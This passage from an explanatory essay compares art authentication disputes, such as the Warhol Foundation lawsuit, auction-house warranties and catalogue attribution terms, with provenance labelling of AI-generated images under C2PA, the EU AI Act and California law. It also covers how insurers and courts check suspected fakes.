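Simon sued in 2007, alleging fraud and a conspiracy to control the market in Warhols. The foundation had raised hundreds of millions of dollars by selling works from Warhol's estate, and its sales agent, Vincent Fremont, had been a founding member of the board. That was a clear conflict of interest, but it did not prove a conspiracy. In November 2010 Simon withdrew his claims and signed a statement that he had no evidence of a conspiracy, though he did not concede that the picture was a fake.

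#### What the case cost

The Warhol Foundation spent about $7 million on its defence. According to Center for Art Law, Simon said he could not afford to fight an organisation spending up to $450,000 a month. Center for Art Law's *Warhol Foundation Kills Antitrust Lawsuit Over Authentication* notes that the foundation had reported assets of $309 million and hired David Boies, one of the country's leading antitrust lawyers, while Simon relied on a small firm and a lawyer who practised alone.

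The foundation called the outcome a complete vindication. In a statement reproduced in Berkshire Fine Arts' *Warhol Foundation Settles Suit* (2013), it said that Simon received no payment. But the case ended before trial, so no court decided whether Warhol had made the picture.

The foundation's insurer at first refused to cover the legal costs. The Art Newspaper reports that the insurer accused the foundation of not giving the notice of specific wrongful acts that the policy required. A court sided with the foundation in 2012, and the insurer settled the following year. Center for Art Law's *Warhol Foundation Wins $6.6 Million Insurance Payment After Six Years* estimates the repayment at $6.6 million. Insurance eventually covered most of the cost, but by then the board had closed.

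### The boards close

The Warhol board had examined about 6,000 works in 16 years. The foundation's director told Fortune (2015), "We got tired of giving money to lawyers," and added that the money would be better spent on artists. Other boards closed around the same time. The Estate of Jean-Michel Basquiat disbanded its committee in September 2012, after 18 years and more than 2,000 works. The Keith Haring Foundation stopped accepting new requests that month.

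Adler and Fortune both link these closures to the lawsuits. The official notices give other reasons. The Basquiat committee believed it had completed its mission, and the Haring Foundation wanted to spend its resources on the charitable aims Haring had set. Fear of lawsuits probably contributed, since foundations have little reason to say so publicly. But Fortune includes Jackson Pollock's board among those that followed Warhol's, while Adler dates its closure to 1996, more than a decade before Simon sued.

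Experts faced lawsuits long before authentication boards existed. In the 1920s the dealer Joseph Duveen was quoted as doubting a supposed Leonardo, and its owner sued him. The judge was suspicious of connoisseurs who claimed "a sixth sense". Duveen eventually settled. Herrick's *The True Cost of Authentication Litigation* (2013) points out that the boards were fairly recent, so the art market had previously managed without them.

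Owners who sue an expert or foundation seldom win. In IFAR's table, suits against the Pollock, Calder and Haring foundations ended in dismissal or a judgment for the foundation. But the prospect of years of legal bills still discourages experts, and Adler reports that many now say nothing when they see a fake. Their silence benefits forgers, as well as dealers who would prefer not to know.

Closing an authentication board does not entirely remove the risk of being sued. Some foundations still prepare catalogues raisonnés, and leaving a picture out of one can lower its price almost as much as a red rejection stamp. IFAR's table includes a London gallery's suit against the company behind the Agnes Martin catalogue. The parties settled in 2019.

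### New York's attempts to protect experts

New York legislators have tried since 2014 to make it harder to sue art authenticators. The state Senate passed a bill in June 2015, and its *Senate Passes Bill to Protect Art Authenticators* (2015) describes experts as victims of "frivolous and costly lawsuits". The Senate passed the bill again in April 2016 (Schechter, *The Effect of Proposed Legislation for Art Authenticators*, 2016). The Assembly, the other chamber, passed neither version.

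Legislators have introduced a version in every two-year session since. The latest, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1381* (2025), was still in committee in September 2026. It would require a person suing an expert to set out the facts in detail and prove the case by "clear and convincing evidence". That is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim must be, roughly, more likely true than not. An expert who won could recover reasonable legal fees.

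These changes would probably discourage some weak claims, but the right to recover fees is useful only if the loser can pay, and Simon said he had run out of money. The bill also excludes experts with a financial interest in the work they are judging. It may not exclude a foundation that owns many similar works but has no stake in the one under review.

### What an auction house guarantees

An art buyer can get money back more easily from an auction house than from an expert. Christie's describes most of what it says about a work as opinion, but it does give a warranty, a promise to refund the buyer if the work is not authentic. The promise has several limits:

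- The buyer must make the claim within five years of the auction.
- It covers only the words in capitals on the first line of the catalogue entry, which usually name the artist. A mistake in the ownership history does not count.
- It does not apply if the heading matched the generally accepted opinion of experts at the time.
- It does not apply if the only proof comes from a scientific method that was unavailable, or unreasonably expensive, when the catalogue came out.
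- Only the original buyer can claim, and only for the purchase price.

Van Meegeren confessed to forging *The Supper at Emmaus* seven years after its sale, so under Christie's current terms the buyer would have been about two years too late to claim. Even a prompt claim would probably have failed, because the attribution matched expert opinion. The warranty protects buyers against an auction house's own mistakes much better than against mistakes that the whole field shares.

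Christie's thinks scholarship on a few kinds of art is too uncertain for even this promise. For Chinese paintings and calligraphy, it will refund the buyer only for a proven forgery, and only within a year.

Sotheby's has offered similar guarantees, including one that Keystone Law describes from the private sale of a painting then attributed to Frans Hals. That guarantee covered a "counterfeit", defined as "an imitation intended to deceive", so an honest misattribution would not have qualified. The sellers had agreed to return the money if Sotheby's decided the picture was counterfeit. A guarantee like this passes much of the cost of a mistake back to the seller, who may dispute it.

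Auction houses can also lose money for their clients by being too cautious. In 2006 Sotheby's sold a version of *The Cardsharps* for £42,000 as the work of a follower of Caravaggio. The buyer, an art historian, declared it a real Caravaggio and valued it at £10 million. The seller sued Sotheby's for negligence and lost in 2015. Spencer's Art Law Journal (2020) quotes the art historian Bendor Grosvenor's estimate that the two sides had spent at least £6 million on lawyers.

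### The vocabulary of doubt

The dispute over *The Cardsharps* turned on what a cautious label is worth. Sotheby's' *Glossary of Terms* explains its labels using the Venetian painter Giovanni Bellini:

| Catalogue wording | What Sotheby's means |
|---|---|
| Giovanni Bellini | In its opinion, a work by the artist |
| Attributed to Giovanni Bellini | Probably by the artist, but with less certainty |
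| Studio of | By an unknown hand in his studio, perhaps under his direction |
| Circle of | By an unidentified artist closely associated with him, not necessarily a pupil |
| Follower of | In his style, by someone working in or near his lifetime |
| Style of, or manner of | In his style, but later |
| After | A copy of a known work by him |

Similarly, "signed" in the glossary means that Sotheby's believes the artist wrote the signature, while "bears a signature" means that it believes someone else added it.

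The labels combine two kinds of information. "Attributed to" means there is doubt about whether Bellini painted the picture. "Studio of" and "after" describe the picture's relationship to him, which Sotheby's may be quite sure of. At Christie's, at least, "attributed to" also removes the warranty. If the firm drops those two words to get a higher price, it may have to refund the buyer.

#### Would grades work for files?

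Signed content records can already describe in some detail how people and AI contributed to a picture. Besides the codes for generated and AI-edited pictures, C2PA has one for composites with at least one AI-made element and another for edits by a person. A platform that reduces all of these to an "AI" label or no label loses useful information, because a photographer who used AI to remove dust from a scan would get the same label as someone who generated a picture of a riot that never happened.

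Grades of confidence are more difficult. China has tried them in labelling rules that took effect in September 2025. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if the file's metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the person posting it declares it, and as suspected if the platform has only detected signs of AI. Viewers can therefore learn something about the kind of evidence behind the label.

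A "suspected" label could still discredit a genuine photograph or help someone dismiss an embarrassing video. Platforms also owe no refund when they choose the wrong label, so they have less reason than an auction house to choose carefully.

It would probably be better to grade what happened to a picture and state the evidence separately. A label could read "Photograph, sky altered with AI, according to the editing program's signed record". Most people would not read all of that on a phone, so a short label that opens into a longer one would suit them better and still give journalists and investigators the detail they need.

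### Who decides which signatures count?

A detailed label depends on someone deciding whose signatures to accept. For content records, this is mainly C2PA, which created its official trust list in January 2024 and opened a conformance programme in June 2025 to decide which products and certificate issuers meet its requirements.

Issuers and products join in different ways. C2PA (2025) says that any organisation that issues certificates and follows its policy can be on the trust list. A camera or editing program needs C2PA's approval before an issuer on the list can give it a signing certificate. According to DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, the product must pass a technical and security evaluation and its maker must complete legal paperwork. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* says that validators can also join if they produce correct results.

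Individual photographers don't need to apply, but they depend on their camera's maker having done so. Anyone can use C2PA's free code to write their own signing software, but validators that rely on the official list will not recognise its signatures unless the software passes the same application process.

It is hard to judge how strict the evaluation is. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), which summarises a talk from before the programme opened, reports that applicants would initially declare their own compliance because auditing was complicated and C2PA wanted to start quickly. C2PA now says that an administering authority vets products, and that some may have to supply evidence from secure hardware when they request a certificate. Vetting an applicant's own declaration gives some assurance, but less than an independent inspection of the product would.

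#### Removing a signer

An issuer can revoke a signer's certificates, as Nikon did with its own after one of its cameras signed a fake. Removing an issuer from the trust list would have a much wider effect, because validators would stop recognising every product that relied on that issuer. C2PA would have to weigh the harm from bad signatures against the harm to honest photographers who used those products.

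C2PA is retiring its older, interim list, which it froze on 1 January 2026. But it says that pictures signed with a certificate on that list while the certificate was valid will always count as valid under the older rules.

#### What a signer owes the viewer

Christie's owes its buyer a refund because the buyer paid under agreed terms. Someone who sees a signed fake in a news feed has usually paid the signer nothing and agreed no terms with it, so there is nothing to refund. If the fake causes real harm, the viewer may be able to sue for fraud or defamation, but would have to prove much more than that the record was wrong. A signer mainly risks losing its certificate and its reputation. That risk may be enough to make a large camera company careful, but it matters less to a company that is about to close.

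### The privacy of people who sign

An accurate record can be more dangerous to some people than a false one. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a study by the US non-profit World Privacy Forum, compares content records to the papers that accompany an oil painting, but warns that content records can carry much more personal information. A record may include who took a picture and where. Companion tools can also connect it to commercial or government identity systems.

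The group has three main concerns. First, people can remove only some sensitive details from a record, and removed information may still be accessible in some cases. Second, C2PA wants creators to choose whether to include personal details, but a company that builds a product can ignore this guidance. Third, distrust of pictures without records pressures people to sign theirs even when they would rather not.

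C2PA has responded to its critics partly through the standard's design. The standard does not require a person's name, and C2PA has moved most identity features into a separate framework. It also asks companies to let people opt in and to support the removal of sensitive details. C2PA concedes a surprising amount to its critics. Its own study of possible harms accepts that tools using the standard "may result in human rights violations" and that governments might abuse them.

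Making names optional protects someone who uses a well-designed camera for their own purposes, but it is much less useful to a freelancer whose only client insists on a named record. The World Privacy Forum finished its technical research in May 2025 and did not review the conformance programme, so it could not say whether the programme would make companies respect people's choices about being named.

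### What the law requires

Labelling laws put many of their duties on the companies that make image generators. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires these companies to mark their output so that software can recognise it. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must also disclose that the result is artificial, although the rule is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work. This duty does not apply to people who make deepfakes for private reasons. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

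Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, with extra time for generators already on the market. The European Commission had proposed giving them until February 2027 to mark their output, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2026. A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply. Under its drafts, companies would combine methods, such as signed metadata and a watermark, because no single method is reliable enough.

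California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, after being postponed from January. Makers of generators with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether a file came from their system. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day. The state attorney general or local government lawyers bring the cases, so a viewer who was misled gets nothing directly.

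From January 2027, the California law requires large platforms to show users a file's provenance information if it follows a widely used standard, and bars them from knowingly removing it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give buyers the option of recording this information. If platforms comply, a photograph's signed provenance information should survive posting much more often than it does now.

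Unlike the art trade's contracts, these laws can require honest labels on files that nobody buys. But they work best on companies with an address and a reputation. A person running a free generator at home can turn the marking off, and a regulator may never find out who did it. The buyer of a forged painting usually knows which dealer to blame, although that did little to help Knoedler's customers until the fraud came to light.

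### Who would pay to check?

A buyer can estimate how much to spend on authenticating a painting. If the painting costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of being a worthless fake, the expected loss is $50,000, so it is reasonable to spend several thousand dollars on pigment tests and a few weeks in archives. Viewers pay nothing for a picture in a news feed, and even if it misleads a million people, each of them may lose too little to justify paying for an investigation.

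The Warhol board averaged about one work a day, while Google's 100 billion watermarked files work out at about 100 million a day. At that rate, Google's tools produced as many files in five or six seconds as the board examined in its whole existence. Checking one day's output at a minute per file would take more than 200,000 people an eight-hour shift. Software therefore has to do most of the checking, and people can study only the few pictures that matter most.

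#### Insurers

Insurers have good reason to check images, because they lose money when they believe a fake. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) shows how AI can turn a photograph of minor car damage into one of serious damage. The law firm suggests asking for several photographs from different angles, with an object of known size in view. An insurer can also ask for the original files, hold a live video call in which an adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera, or, for some claims, send someone to look at the car.

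Most of these checks require the claimant to produce more evidence and don't depend on finding traces of AI in the picture. The car is also still there to inspect. A social network can't ask every user who posts footage of a flood to go back and film it again.

Debevoise also warns that insurers who go too far in guarding against fraud may delay or reject honest claims. Many policies let the insurer refuse a whole claim if the claimant exaggerated real damage, but insurers who can't firmly prove fraud often pay only the undisputed part.

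#### Courts

Courts also have time to examine individual pictures. In a US federal court, someone who offers a photograph as evidence must show enough for a reasonable person to conclude that it is what they say it is. Often a witness who was there testifies that it shows the scene accurately. The other side can question the witness, ask for the original file or hire its own expert.

Courts can also penalize people who submit fake evidence. In September 2025 a California judge concluded that a video in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, which supposedly showed a witness speaking, was a deepfake, and dismissed the entire case brought by the people who had submitted it. But a thorough examination costs money in court too, and someone with a genuine video may have to give up, as Simon did, because the other side can afford more experts.
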